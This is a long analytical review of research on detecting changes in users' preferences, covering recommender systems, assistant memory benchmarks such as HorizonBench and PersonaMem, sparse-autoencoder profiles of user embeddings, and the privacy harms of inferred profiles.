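1. Describe each month's reviews in text, and have a small language model turn the text into a list of numbers.
2. Subtract the previous month's list from the latest one to get a direction of change.
3. Predict next month's list from the whole sequence.
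4. Combine the direction, the prediction and an average that favours recent months into one representation of the user, and rank items by how well they match it.

Because training rewards a consistent direction, if someone moved from casual clothes towards sportswear last month, the model leans towards more sportswear this month.

Bae tests whether each system can pick out the item a person reviewed next from among 999 others. The main score, NDCG@10, is 1 if the right item comes first, 0.5 if it comes third and 0 if it falls outside the top ten. MEMOIR averaged 0.0643, and UniSRec, the best of seven competing systems, averaged 0.0641. UniSRec uses item descriptions but has no monthly windows. It put the right item in the top ten more often (11.8% of the time against 10.8%), but MEMOIR tended to rank the item higher when it did. MEMOIR scored about 18% higher than SASRec, a well-known system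 that uses no text.

Bae then removed parts of MEMOIR to find the source of that 18%.

| Version | NDCG@10 |
| --- | --- |
| Full model | 0.0643 |
| Without the training terms for change over time | 0.0642 |
| Without only the term for a consistent direction | 0.0644 |
| Without monthly windows | 0.0633 |
| With random starting values instead of item descriptions | 0.0650 |

No single component accounts for the gain. Removing the monthly windows, the central idea in the design, reduced performance by 1.6%, and the version that ignored the item descriptions performed best. Bae says this result was unexpected.

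Setting the maximum number of windows to 3, 6 or 12 gave the same hit rate to four decimal places, and Bae concludes that the model is insensitive to this setting. However, users had 5.7 windows on average, so a limit of 3 should have cut many histories short and changed at least a few rankings. The identical results may mean that the setting never took effect.

MEMOIR's advantage over UniSRec did not grow steadily with users' drift scores, although it should have if MEMOIR's strength were following change. MEMOIR was 0.0041 ahead among the quarter of users with the highest scores, 0.0032 behind in the middle half and 0.0011 ahead in the lowest quarter. Bae suggests that users in the middle half may go back and forth between preferences, which the training penalises, but has not tested this. The drift score is also a poor measure of whose preferences changed, since it partly reflects how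 few reviews someone writes in a month.

### Why better predictions do not prove that a system detected a change

Even a clear win on next-item prediction would not show that a recommender is better at following preference shifts, because most of the items in such a test do not come after a shift. Suppose 5% of them do. Recommender A places 10% of the items in its top ten, whether or not they follow a shift. Recommender B places 11% of the ordinary items in its top ten but none of the items that follow a shift. B still has the higher overall score, 10.45% compared with A's 10%.

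Some purchases also follow each other in a predictable order. A person who buys a phone often buys a case next, and a system can learn this without modeling changes in taste. Exposure causes a similar problem. If the app fills Nora's June feed with parenting videos, a system can easily predict that the next video she finishes will be about parenting, even if she would have chosen another topic from a wider selection.

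A more informative test would separately score the items that come after a shift in preferences. Shopping and viewing logs do not contain independent evidence of when people's preferences changed, so the test would need another source, such as repeated surveys.

### Spotify's taste profiles over one week

*Textual User Taste* (Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues, 2026) describes readable profiles that Spotify writes for millions of listeners. A language model receives totals of what each listener played, followed and hid over several periods, then describes their listening routines and their taste in music, podcasts and audiobooks.

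The profiles contain information about the individual listener. A language model had to rank five tracks, one of which the listener later played. Its average score was 0.656 without a profile, 0.776 with the listener's own profile and 0.477 with somebody else's, where 1 means always ranking the played track first. Spotify's numerical record of behaviour predicted future tracks better than the text profiles did, and combining the two worked best.

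To test stability, Fazelnia and colleagues regenerated profiles after three and seven days. The new profiles scored 0.954 and 0.955 for similarity to the originals, on a scale where 1 is identical. But about 95% of the inputs were also unchanged after three days, and 94.4% after seven, so the result shows that the model describes the same listening in much the same way each time. It doesn't show whether profiles follow changing preferences, because a profile that Spotify never updated would score 1. Fazelnia and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the response to real preference change for future work.

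In tests, adding a request such as "more jazz" to a listener's profile raised the share of top-20 recommendations that fitted the request from 56% to 74%. Requests for less of something backfired. After "no electronic music", recommendations moved towards electronic music, because the numerical version of the text captures the topic but largely loses the "no". This is a serious weakness in a system meant to follow changing preferences, since many changes involve no longer liking something.

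### Assistants and stated changes

Researchers testing assistants can write a preference change into the conversation history themselves. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduced PersonaMem, an early benchmark of this kind built around 20 invented people. Each person talks to a chatbot in up to 60 sessions about subjects such as food, travel and therapy. In one example, someone who likes pizza later mentions a gluten allergy and starts exploring gluten-free food. The tested model then chooses among four replies, some of which rely on outdated facts.

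The best models of the time scored about 52%, where guessing would give 25%. Across 15 models, average accuracy was 72% on questions about why a preference had changed and 62% on questions about how it had developed. It was only 43% on recommendations that had to fit the current preference, so the models could often describe a change that they then failed to use.

However, the invented users often state their new preference outright. A wrong answer could mean that the model missed the statement or that it found the statement but didn't apply it. Real users are also less explicit. Nora might once have told an assistant that she enjoys long, elaborate recipes. Months later, while discussing leave from work, she mentions that the baby has arrived, and the week after that she asks for dinner ideas. She has never said that she now wants something quick.

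### How often life events change preferences

In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) test whether models can make that kind of inference. To make their invented users realistic, they first measured how often events change real people's preferences.

Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys, about two weeks apart. In each survey, they rated 52 everyday preferences, such as spicy food, crowded places and taking risks, on a seven-point scale. They also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks, chose six preferences it might affect, and rated those. In the next survey, they reported whether they had done it and rated the same six again. The full dataset is public and has 83,024 ratings.

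Li and colleagues count an event as changing a person's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 events that took place or were under way and had complete ratings, 17.5% met this definition (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). The ratings that moved changed by 3.64 points on average.

The figure depends heavily on the three-point threshold. It would be 69.6% with a threshold of one point, 45.7% with two and 6.6% with four.

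It also includes changes that the event did not cause. People give slightly different ratings from one survey to the next even when nothing has happened. If each rating had an independent 13% chance of randomly jumping three points, about 18% of events would meet the definition even if they had no effect. Comparing these events with ones that people cancelled would help separate the changes that events caused from those they didn't. The estimate leaves out cancelled and delayed events, but the data include them, so others can make the comparison.

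The participants were also unusual. About 87% worked in data annotation or AI training, 80% were single and nearly all were under 40. The events were new experiences they had planned for the next two weeks, and most were presumably milder than the fires and career changes in the benchmark. The 17.5% figure is best used as a rough guide for building invented users, and it doesn't show how often an event like becoming a parent changes what someone wants.

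### What HorizonBench found

The benchmark has 360 invented users, each with a six-month conversation history averaging 4,300 turns. A program first decides what each user prefers and when that changes. Each life event has a 15% chance of changing a group of related preferences. Language models then write the conversations, in which the user mentions the event without saying what she now prefers. In some histories, later conversations also express the new preference.

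One invented user runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, after a breakup, she finds the assistant's stories comforting. Over the autumn her restaurant has a fire, the community helps her rebuild, and she wins a national award. By the end of November she prefers step-by-step plans. In December, the night before a radio debate, she asks for a boost of confidence. The tested model chooses among five replies. The correct one is a three-step plan, and one of the wrong ones is an inspiring story, which fits her old preference.

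Li and colleagues began with 45,006 such questions and kept the 4,245 that five language models all got wrong without seeing the history. This removed questions whose answers were easy to guess, but it also kept questions whose right answer looks wrong at first sight. A model can therefore score below the 20% expected from guessing, and ten of the 25 models did, including GPT-5 at 13.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest at 52.8%, followed by the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 47.8%. When the researchers loosened the filter to keep questions that at least three of the five models got wrong, average accuracy rose by 11.9 points. The scores are therefore useful for comparing conditions, but 52.8% does not mean that an assistant misjudges its users half the time.

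When they made errors, all 25 models chose the reply that matched an outdated preference disproportionately often. That reply accounted for an average of 29.2% of errors, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies. The excess was statistically significant for 23 of the models. All 25 also did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones.

Both effects were small in the main test. Average accuracy was 25.1% on changed preferences and 27.9% on unchanged ones, so most of the difficulty did not come from change. The pull toward the outdated reply was stronger in some other versions of the test. With shorter histories, in which the user had expressed the preference within the past two weeks, the outdated reply accounted for 47.7% of errors, which can't be explained by forgetting something from months ago.

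The clearest evidence comes from a smaller test of two newer models on 200 questions. Using their records of each history, the researchers gave the models only the relevant conversations, then added one sentence in which the user states the new preference.

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
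| Relevant conversations plus a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Removing everything irrelevant from the history didn't improve accuracy, so the models weren't simply overlooking the evidence in a long history. Stating the change in preference raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. These gains are a reasonable measure of how often each model failed to infer the new preference from the event.

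GPT-6 Astra was wrong about half the time even after the user had told it what she wanted. Misreading her replies explains only part of this, since the model correctly identified the preference behind 82% of the replies when it saw them one at a time.

Some of the questions may also have debatable answers. The researchers showed three people the user's old preference and her side of the conversation about the event, then asked which of five preferences the user now had. The majority chose the intended answer for 87% of 60 questions. But ambiguity can't explain most of the models' errors, because the 25 models averaged only 29.9% accuracy on the 42 questions where all three people agreed.

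All 60 questions involved an event that had changed a preference, so they did not test the harder task of judging whether an event changed anything. In the human data, most events seem to change little, so an assistant that revised its view of Nora's preferences after every piece of news would usually be wrong. Often the sensible response is to ask her, which a multiple-choice test does not allow.

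### Why memory tools did not help

Many assistants cannot reread months of conversation for every request, so they search the history for relevant passages. On HorizonBench, Claude Opus 4.5's score on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.2% when it was given only the ten passages that best matched the question's wording.

Nora's case shows why. A search for "dinner ideas" finds the old conversation about elaborate recipes, but not the one about leave from work, which doesn't mention food. In HorizonBench, searching by exact words found the conversation about the crucial event for 18.5% of questions, while picking the same number of passages at random would have found it for 22.1%. Searching by meaning did no better. Mem0, a commercial tool that extracts facts as conversations arrive, barely changed GPT-4.1's score, which was 19.9% with the tool and 19.3% with the full history.

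The main results cover models up to Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper gives no score for any later Claude model and does not test GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon answered only small subsets of the questions, the largest being the sample of 200. Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5% on that sample, which suggests that newer models can do clearly better than 52.8%, although the sampling error is about seven points either way.

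### Preferences that expire

Some preferences end without being replaced. Once Nora's sister and the newborn have gone home, an assistant should stop suggesting sleep routines. PersonaMem-v3, the 2026 successor to the benchmark with 20 invented people, includes tests for such cases. Jiang and colleagues took 200 composite users from Meta's engagement data and had GPT-5.5 add biographies, messages, chatbot sessions and calendars. In one test, the model must answer a new question without bringing up a short-term interest that has ended, such as planning a cruise or shipping a car.

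GPT-5.5 did best when it worked from a summary that it had written and updated itself, relying on an expired preference in 25.7% of cases. When it used Mem0 to retrieve separate facts, the rate was 51.4%. A retrieved note that someone is planning a cruise can match a question about holidays even if it is two weeks out of date.

This appears to conflict with HorizonBench, where working from notes reduced accuracy. One possible explanation is that summaries tend to drop details, which helps when the model should stop acting on an interest but hurts when it must combine an old preference with a passing remark about an event. Another PersonaMem-v3 test fits this explanation. In that test, the model ranks posts both before and after an interest expires, so it has to use the interest while it lasts.

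| How GPT-5.5 used the history | Not reviving expired interests | Ranking before and after expiry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read all of it | 73 | 56 |
| Read its own summary | 80 | 46 |
| Retrieved facts with Mem0 | 57 | 58 |
| Searched files as an agent | 68 | 60 |

The summary scored best on the first test and worst on the second. The tests use different tasks and scoring methods, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it shows that a system could appear to follow change well just because it forgets quickly.

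Jiang and colleagues found that allowing longer summaries preserved more facts but barely changed overall accuracy. Doubling the limit from about 4,000 to 8,000 tokens (word fragments) raised the share of facts that survived repeated updates from 83% to 91%. The models still did worst when the evidence came from the middle of the history.

### What pooled histories show about individuals

Jiang and colleagues also examined how interests changed in the engagement data, using 1,554 trajectories that each follow one user's activity in one category over 30 days. In 77% the user kept returning to the category, in 13% the interest faded, in 8% it grew, and in 1% there was a brief burst.

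The users are composites that Fostiropoulos and colleagues drew from pooled and shuffled histories, so the results don't show that about three-quarters of real people's interests are stable. Jiang and colleagues write that the process keeps no individual's traceable trajectory, although elsewhere they describe the users as real.

Pooling can hide a change in one person's interests. If ten equally active people each spend 30% of their viewing on cooking and one of them gives it up, the pooled share falls only to 27%, which looks like a stable interest. Because the groups consist of people with the same interests, those interests will keep appearing in the pooled data even after one member loses them.

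Pooling can also create changes that nobody experienced. If a keen gardener in the group was away for the first two weeks of the month, the composite user seems to develop an interest in gardening. Both examples assume that the events kept their original dates. If the shuffling changed those dates too, the trends would mean very little.

The researchers looked at sustained trajectories, so brief bursts were bound to be rare, and 30 days is too short to show most lasting changes. The percentages describe patterns in the benchmark, which helps in interpreting its scores, but estimating how often individuals change would require each person's own history, preferably over a year or more.

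### Over-personalisation

An accurate, up-to-date profile can still make an assistant worse. Over-personalisation means using true personal information where it is irrelevant, repetitive or intrusive. In one of PersonaMem-v3's examples, a hotel recommendation mentions the user's earlier interest in facial surgery. In another, an assistant answers a question about buying a car by urging the user to focus on an upcoming presentation it knows about from her calendar.

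Jiang and colleagues tested whether models avoid using personal information when a question doesn't require it, when the history includes a sensitive event, and when the user has asked them not to use a particular detail. GPT-5.5 scored 75.4% across these tests with the full history and 71.0% with its own summary. Gemini 3.5 Flash did better with a summary, scoring 69.9% compared with 57.0% with the full history. The difference was largest for sensitive events such as an illness or a divorce, where Gemini revealed private information in 36.6% of cases with the full history and 6.5% with a summary.

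The researchers then added 40 posts about sensitive events to the summaries, which lowered Gemini's score by 5.5 points and GPT-5.5's by 2.5. Adding 40 ordinary posts made almost no difference. Both models also did better with summaries written by GPT-5.5 than with those written by Gemini. The results therefore depend on both what a summary includes and which model reads it, so a company that replaces its model could change how discreet its assistant is without changing anyone's profile.

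These scores call for caution because the judge, GPT-5.5, also helped create the users, checked the questions, and was one of the models tested. Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with its quality checks 89% of the time, which is somewhat reassuring, but two language models may apply the same standard for what feels intrusive.

Restraint is also easy to achieve by ignoring the user. An assistant with no profile could not reveal Nora's pregnancy, but it also would not know to avoid suggesting soft cheese for dinner. Tests therefore need to report scores for restraint beside scores for useful personalisation. PersonaMem-v3 combines both with feed ranking and tasks such as replying to messages. The best system overall was Claude Opus 4.8 working as an agent, which scored 53.7%.

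## Turning behaviour into profiles that people can read

Many services store each person's behaviour as a user embedding, a list of perhaps 128 or 256 numbers that a model uses to compare people and choose what to show them. An analyst can measure how much Nora's embedding changed between January and June, but no single number in it represents an interest such as parenting. To get a readable profile, the analyst can break the embedding down into named features or have a language model write statements about Nora from records of her behaviour.

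### User embeddings as mixtures

Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, break down embeddings. The researchers, who work at Amazon, start from the idea of a behavioural mode, a recurring pattern of behaviour that many users share, such as that of a new parent or a keen gardener. They assume that each person combines a few modes and that each purchase or view comes from one of them. If a person's embedding is the average of the embeddings of the items she chose, it is then roughly a weighted sum:

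u ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_K d_K

Here u is the user's embedding and K is the number of modes. Each d is the average embedding of the items that one mode produces, and each w is the share of her behaviour that comes from that mode. The weights add up to 1, and most of them are zero.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers and there are three modes: parenting at (1, 0), cooking at (0, 1) and travel at (−0.6, 0.8). In June, parenting makes up 0.5 of Nora's behaviour, cooking 0.3 and travel 0.2, so her embedding is:

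u = 0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1) + 0.2 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.38, 0.46)

Each of the two numbers combines more than one mode. The first, for example, is her parenting weight minus part of her travel weight. Researchers call this superposition.

The equation holds on average for embeddings that are the mean of a person's items. It is only an approximation for neural networks that process a whole sequence of items, because their computation is more complicated.

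### How a sparse autoencoder separates the modes

The analyst starts with only the embeddings, and has to work out both the modes and the weights. Kozaczuk and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network that became popular as a tool for interpreting language models. Its encoder turns an embedding into a long list of feature weights, replacing any negative weight with zero. Its decoder multiplies each weight by that feature's direction and adds up the results to rebuild the embedding. Training minimises this loss:

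loss = ‖û − u‖² + λ(ŵ₁ + ŵ₂ + …)

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt embedding, û. The second term is the sum of the feature weights, scaled by λ. Without this second term, the network could rebuild every embedding from dozens of features, none of which would mean much by itself.

Nora's embedding, (0.38, 0.46), can also be written as 0.38 of parenting plus 0.46 of cooking, with no travel. Both versions reproduce the embedding exactly, but the true weights add up to 1.00 and the false ones to 0.84, so the false version has the lower loss. Such coincidences are less likely in real embeddings, which have many more dimensions, but an SAE is still not guaranteed to find the true modes.

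Once the SAE has learned its features, a language model names them. For each feature, it reads the histories of 10 people with high weights and 10 random people for comparison. It then writes a name such as "Premium_Dog_Food_Buyers", a one-sentence description and a confidence score. For 512 features this takes about 10,000 example histories, however many users the service has. For a service with many users, this takes much less computation than having a language model describe each one.

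A feature's name is only a guess about what the people who score high on it have in common. When the researchers applied the method to film ratings from the MovieLens website, some features tracked how many films people watched, regardless of their taste. They had to detect these features separately and relabel them.

### A test on invented shoppers

Kozaczuk and colleagues tested whether an SAE finds the right modes by using synthetic users whose modes they already knew. They had one language model invent 75 modes and another write purchase histories for 100,000 users, each combining two to six modes. Between 5% and 20% of each user's purchases were unrelated to their modes. They turned the histories into embeddings, trained an SAE with 300 features, and counted a mode as recovered if some feature pointed in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7).

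On embeddings from a neural recommender, the SAE recovered 73 of the 75 modes (97%). FastICA, an older method that looks for statistically independent components, recovered 59%. K-means, which groups similar users and treats the centre of each group as a feature, recovered 52%.

The SAE was less good at estimating how much each mode applied to a given person. Its estimated weights had an average similarity of 0.58 to the true ones, compared with 0.53 for FastICA and 0.78 for the best possible linear method. These weights matter more than the list of modes when profiling an individual.

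The SAE also tended to split one mode across several features, as if "new parent" were split into newborn clothes and baby food. In a test on simpler embeddings, the typical correlation between a feature and its best-matching mode was only about 0.35. Merging features with similar directions raised it to about 0.70. FastICA's individual features matched single modes more cleanly than even the SAE's merged features did, but FastICA recovered fewer of the modes' directions.

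These results show that the method can work when its assumptions are true. The researchers built the invented shoppers from a fixed set of modes, so the test can't show whether real people's behaviour is organised that way.

### Finding new parents among real shoppers

For data on real behaviour, the researchers used the Amazon purchases of 5,027 American consumers who had also answered a survey about their lives. They split each person's purchase history into six-month windows, counted purchases in 1,864 categories, and compressed each window into 128 numbers. The SAE had 512 features, of which about 23 were active in a typical window.

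They then used plain-language queries to search for people. Given a query such as "new parents", a language model rates how relevant each named feature is, and the system ranks people by their total weight on the relevant features. Unlike lookalike modelling, the method advertisers usually use, this search doesn't need a starting list of known new parents.

According to the survey answers, 226 of 4,373 people (5.2%) had become parents in 2021 and 21.5% had moved home. The table gives the average results for the two searches.

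| Method | Lift | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAE | 5.30 | 0.715 |
| FastICA | 4.75 | 0.713 |
| K-means | 4.29 | 0.676 |
| Comparing the query with the names of purchased categories | 2.13 | 0.636 |

Lift is the share of real cases among the top-ranked people divided by the share of real cases in the whole population, where the number of top-ranked people equals the total number of real cases. A lift of 5.3 means that the top of the list contains 5.3 times as many real cases as a random list of the same length. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the event ranks above a randomly chosen person who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

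The lift differed greatly between the two events, which the average does not show. Since 21.5% of people had moved, even a perfect list of movers would have a lift of only 4.65. The lift for new parents must then have been at least 5.95, and it was at most 9.6 if the search for movers did no worse than chance. At those lifts, a list of 226 people would contain between about 70 and 112 real new parents, compared with 12 on a random list. Between 50% and 69% of the people on the list would still not have reported a new child, and the list would miss an equal number of real new parents.

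The AUROC of 0.715 also means that someone without the event ranked higher in more than a quarter of such pairs. Both figures can be true because some new parents buy a lot of baby products on Amazon and are easy to find, while others buy them elsewhere. About 12% of the people who had an event scored zero because no features relevant to the search were active for them.

The search also used purchases from 2021 onwards, so it could recognise new parents from what they bought after the birth instead of having to predict it. The researchers left out other events in the survey, including divorces and job changes, because they had too few cases or didn't noticeably change what people bought. The results therefore apply to events that noticeably change people's shopping.

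The SAE's advantage over simpler methods is modest. When the researchers had a different language model name the features in one of their five training runs, the SAE's lead over FastICA in lift fell from 0.32 to about 0.03. On the film ratings, the SAE ranked people no better than K-means, but it described audiences with less repetition. For fans of *Jurassic Park*, the top five K-means features were all variations on comedy, while the SAE's covered five themes, including science fiction and action.

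### Are the features real?

A plausible name for a feature is weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found something real. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared fully trained SAEs for language models with versions whose feature directions or activity patterns were fixed at random values. The random versions scored nearly as well for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and about the same for editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

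Kozaczuk and colleagues tested a partly random SAE of this kind on their invented shoppers. It performed about as well as the trained one only when they compressed the embeddings heavily. They didn't test it on the real shoppers, where the result would have been most informative.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE can fail to recover the true features in general but recovers them fully when they are extremely sparse. The number of modes a typical person combines therefore matters, but nobody knows it for real users.

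An SAE may also be unnecessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that certain neurons in language models form as sparse a set of features as an SAE does. In the invented-shopper test, individual embedding numbers matched modes much less well than SAE features did. But the researchers running that test had first mixed those numbers together at random, so the comparison is weak evidence about embeddings in actual use.

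Another option is to build the recommender with readable parts from the start. Kozaczuk and colleagues and *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) both add an SAE after the recommender is built. The SAE has no effect on what the system recommends, so its features may not be the ones that drive recommendations. Vančura and Alves (2026), in *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations from Interactions*, instead trained a recommender whose own embeddings are mostly zeros and whose nonzero values correspond to recognisable groups of items. They made the embeddings ten times smaller with no loss of accuracy, and a hundred times smaller with a 2.5% loss.

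### Profiles written as statements

A language model can also write a profile without using an embedding at all. Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, describe General User Models (GUMs), which turn screenshots, emails and notifications into short statements about a person. The process has four steps:

1. Transcribe what is on the screen, and filter out anything the user would not expect the profile to contain, such as a bank password.
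2. Write statements about the user, each with an explanation, a confidence score from 1 to 10 and a score for how quickly it will go out of date.
3. Search the existing profile for similar statements.
4. Rewrite the old statements in light of the new evidence, and give them new confidence scores.

In the paper's example, the profile includes a statement, with a confidence of 6, that the user sometimes looks at ice cream recipes while writing. The system then detects the user sending such recipes to a colleague during a meeting. It combines the two into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10. The new statement also makes a stronger claim than the old one. Contradictory evidence can lower the confidence instead, and a statement whose confidence reaches zero stays on file but no longer appears in ordinary searches.

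In a test, 18 people each built a profile from 200 emails and judged a sample of its statements. They rated 76% as correct. The figure was 73% for a version without the search step and 74% for one without searching or revising, so these steps didn't clearly make the statements more accurate.

The search step improved the system's confidence scores. Shaikh and colleagues measured these with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 if the statement was correct, 0 if not). Lower is better, and the full system scored 0.17, compared with 0.36 without the search step.

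The paper describes the scores as well calibrated, but giving every statement the same confidence of 0.76 would have produced a Brier score of about 0.18. In a second test, five people let the system watch their screens for five days. The system's statements were correct 79% of the time, but its Brier score was 0.28, and a constant confidence of 0.79 would have scored better, at about 0.17. Most of the error came from too little confidence in true statements, and every statement with the maximum confidence in the email test was correct. The scores may therefore still help to rank statements, but a confidence of 0.4 doesn't mean a 40% chance of being true.

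Some errors came from treating everything on the screen as evidence about the user. One participant's profile included a fairly confident statement about their interests that was based on a phishing email. Later systems make such errors easier to trace. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) uses the GUM method in Coco, a desktop assistant that links each statement to the observations behind it. Monteiro and colleagues adapted the method to people's ChatGPT histories, so users could trace each inference to particular messages and react to it. With links like these, Nora could see whether "new parent" came from her own searches or from helping her sister.

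Written statements can also go much further beyond the evidence than a feature based on purchase categories. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (2026) argues that earlier systems record what people do or like without connecting it to their long-term goals, and tries to infer those goals. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) instructs a model to work out what users think and feel from what they do. These statements might explain why someone's behaviour changed, but they are harder to check against a log.

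### Naming what changed

With either kind of profile, an analyst could compare two windows and say what changed. In the two-number example, Nora's embedding moves from (−0.08, 0.84) in January to (0.38, 0.46) in June, a change that a reader can't interpret. If an SAE recovered her weights correctly, subtracting her January weights from her June weights would show parenting up by 0.4, cooking down by 0.3 and travel down by 0.1.

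Comparing profiles over time only works if the embedding model and the SAE stay the same, because retraining either one can rearrange the features. The analyst should first merge split features. Otherwise, a parent who moves from buying newborn clothes to buying toddler clothes could seem to have lost one interest and gained another. Because the weights are shares, the weight for cooking can fall even if Nora watches as many recipes as before.

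The analyst would need to keep dated copies of written profiles, since a GUM rewrites its statements as it goes. She could then match statements between copies and list those that are new, missing or given a different confidence. Some differences will be only in the wording, so it would help to generate the profile twice from the same data and see how much it varies. A statement may also be missing only because its topic hasn't come up recently.

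The GUM search step is also a problem for changes over several months, because it multiplies a statement's relevance by exp(−2 × decay score × age in days). Even with the lowest decay score, 0.1, a statement has only 0.25% of its original relevance after 30 days. Unless the system turns off this decay, it may not find Nora's January statements when it needs to revise them in June. Even if it finds them, it may not revise them correctly, since models in HorizonBench often failed to infer a new preference from a life event.

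*Human-Oriented World Model* (2026) proposes a useful check for updated profiles. One copy of a user model keeps adapting while another is frozen, and both receive the same later observations. If the updated copy predicts Nora's behaviour in July no better than the copy frozen in January, the changes it recorded probably weren't important.

Kozaczuk and colleagues divided their shopping data into six-month windows but did not study change over time. They suggest that changes in people's modes may signal shifts in preferences or circumstances, but leave this for future work.

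### Seven weeks of network traffic

In *From Packets to Patterns*, Mahmood, El-Shahawy and colleagues (2026) followed named features within individuals. They recorded the encrypted phone traffic of 42 university students over seven weeks, and had enough data to analyse 25 of them. Encryption hid the content, but the researchers could see which services each phone contacted, when, and how much data it exchanged. The students also filled in weekly surveys about sleep, stress and loneliness.

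A neural network turned each hour of traffic into an embedding, and a sparse autoencoder broke the embeddings down into features. The researchers kept the 70 features that appeared across enough students and named them by app and time of day, such as "late-night social media (11pm–1am)". They then split each feature into a student's average over the whole study and each week's difference from that average. Comparing the averages shows how students differ from each other, while the weekly differences show how one student changes.

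The distinction matters because the two can show opposite patterns. Students who streamed more overall tended to be lonelier. But in weeks when a student streamed more than usual in the afternoon, as measured by one feature, loneliness was lower by 0.32 points on a 3-to-9 scale for each standard deviation of extra streaming.

After statistical corrections and further checks, 14 associations between learned features and survey answers remained. Those for stress mostly reflected differences between students, while those for loneliness mostly reflected changes within individual students. Standard measures, such as total streaming or the regularity of phone use, produced five associations, none of which reflected changes within individual students. This suggests that learned features can pick up personal changes that simpler measures miss, although there were also more learned features to test.

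The study had 25 students and 124 weekly observations, so the researchers describe the results as a source of hypotheses. The features describe routines rather than preferences, and their names can be ambiguous. Loneliness was higher in weeks with more "late-night phone inactivity", but the traffic can't show whether a student was asleep or lying awake.

### Easier to audit, easier to search

An auditor could search the names of an embedding's features for sensitive information, such as pregnancy, illness or debt, then exclude those features from advertising or subtract them from the embedding. A service could also let people use the named features to adjust their own recommendations.

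Kozaczuk and colleagues point out that sensitive features can be removed, but they don't test how well removal works. In Nora's case, if an SAE put parenting at 0.38 instead of 0.5, subtracting it would leave about a quarter of the parenting signal behind. Removal is harder when parenting is split across several features, because an auditor who removes "newborn clothes" might miss "baby food". The auditor should therefore train a new classifier on the edited embeddings and check that it can no longer identify new parents.

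The same feature names also make it easier for others to find vulnerable people. Anyone with the embeddings and a few example histories for naming the features could type in a description of such people and get a ranked list, without knowing any of them in advance. The list would contain many mistakes, but these would matter less to an advertiser than to the people wrongly included. Some traits are hard to find this way. When the researchers searched the film data for groups by age, gender and occupation, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

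Written profiles have the same double effect, and searching them takes even less skill. In a GUM, users can read, edit and delete statements, and the privacy filter removes some material before it reaches the profile. Participants still flagged 7 of 180 statements as violating their privacy. Shaikh and colleagues warn that others could use these profiles for persuasion, advertising or surveillance, and recommend keeping them on the user's own computer or personal infrastructure.

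That protects the profile, but not the data someone else could use to build one. Mahmood and colleagues note that internet providers, employers and universities already see the kind of traffic they analysed. Any of these organisations could try to estimate people's stress or loneliness without telling them, leaving them with no profile to inspect.

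## What profiles have revealed about real people

A profile can harm someone in at least three ways:

- **Disclosing something true**, such as an illness she has kept to herself.
- **Prompting someone to act on a false inference**, as when an insurer treats a healthy person as ill.
- **Exposing a change in her life**, such as a pregnancy or the loss of a job, before she is ready to tell anyone. Timing matters here, because a pregnancy that everyone will know about by autumn could still cost Nora a promotion in spring.

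Researchers have looked for evidence of these harms in donated chat histories, recorded Facebook advertisements and the data that chatbot websites send to other companies.

### What ChatGPT remembered about 80 people

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the memories that ChatGPT had saved about real users. Eighty people requested copies of their ChatGPT data and donated them. About a third were American, and most of the rest were European. All were fairly heavy users, with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days of active use.

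ChatGPT saves a memory by calling an internal tool, which leaves a record in the user's history. The researchers found 2,050 of these records, belonging to 65 of the 80 people, and traced each one back to the message that triggered it.

| What the memory entries contained | Share of entries | How the researchers measured it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No detected request to remember | 96% | Keyword search |
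| Personal data | 28% | Labels from GPT-4o |
| Especially sensitive data, such as health or religion | 7% | Labels from GPT-4o |
| Psychological content | 52% | Labels from GPT-4o |

The 96% figure depends on a search for words such as "remember", "store" and "save" in the user's message. The search would miss "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian" and would wrongly count "how do I store fresh pasta?" as a request. The search terms listed in the paper are all English, but 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. If those people wrote half the messages behind the entries and the search missed all their requests, the true share of requested memories might be about 8% instead of 4%. The search would have to have missed many more requests than that to change the conclusion that ChatGPT usually saves memories without being asked.

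OpenAI told users on its help page in January 2026 that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked, and users can review and delete saved memories.

The 28% figure is much less certain. Two of the researchers checked 100 English entries for personal and sensitive data, and their labels matched GPT-4o's only 74% of the time on average. If people and the model disagree about 26% of entries, a human count of personal data could in principle be anywhere from 2% to 54%. GPT-4o also seems to have used a narrower definition of personal data than EU law, which includes almost any information about an identifiable person.

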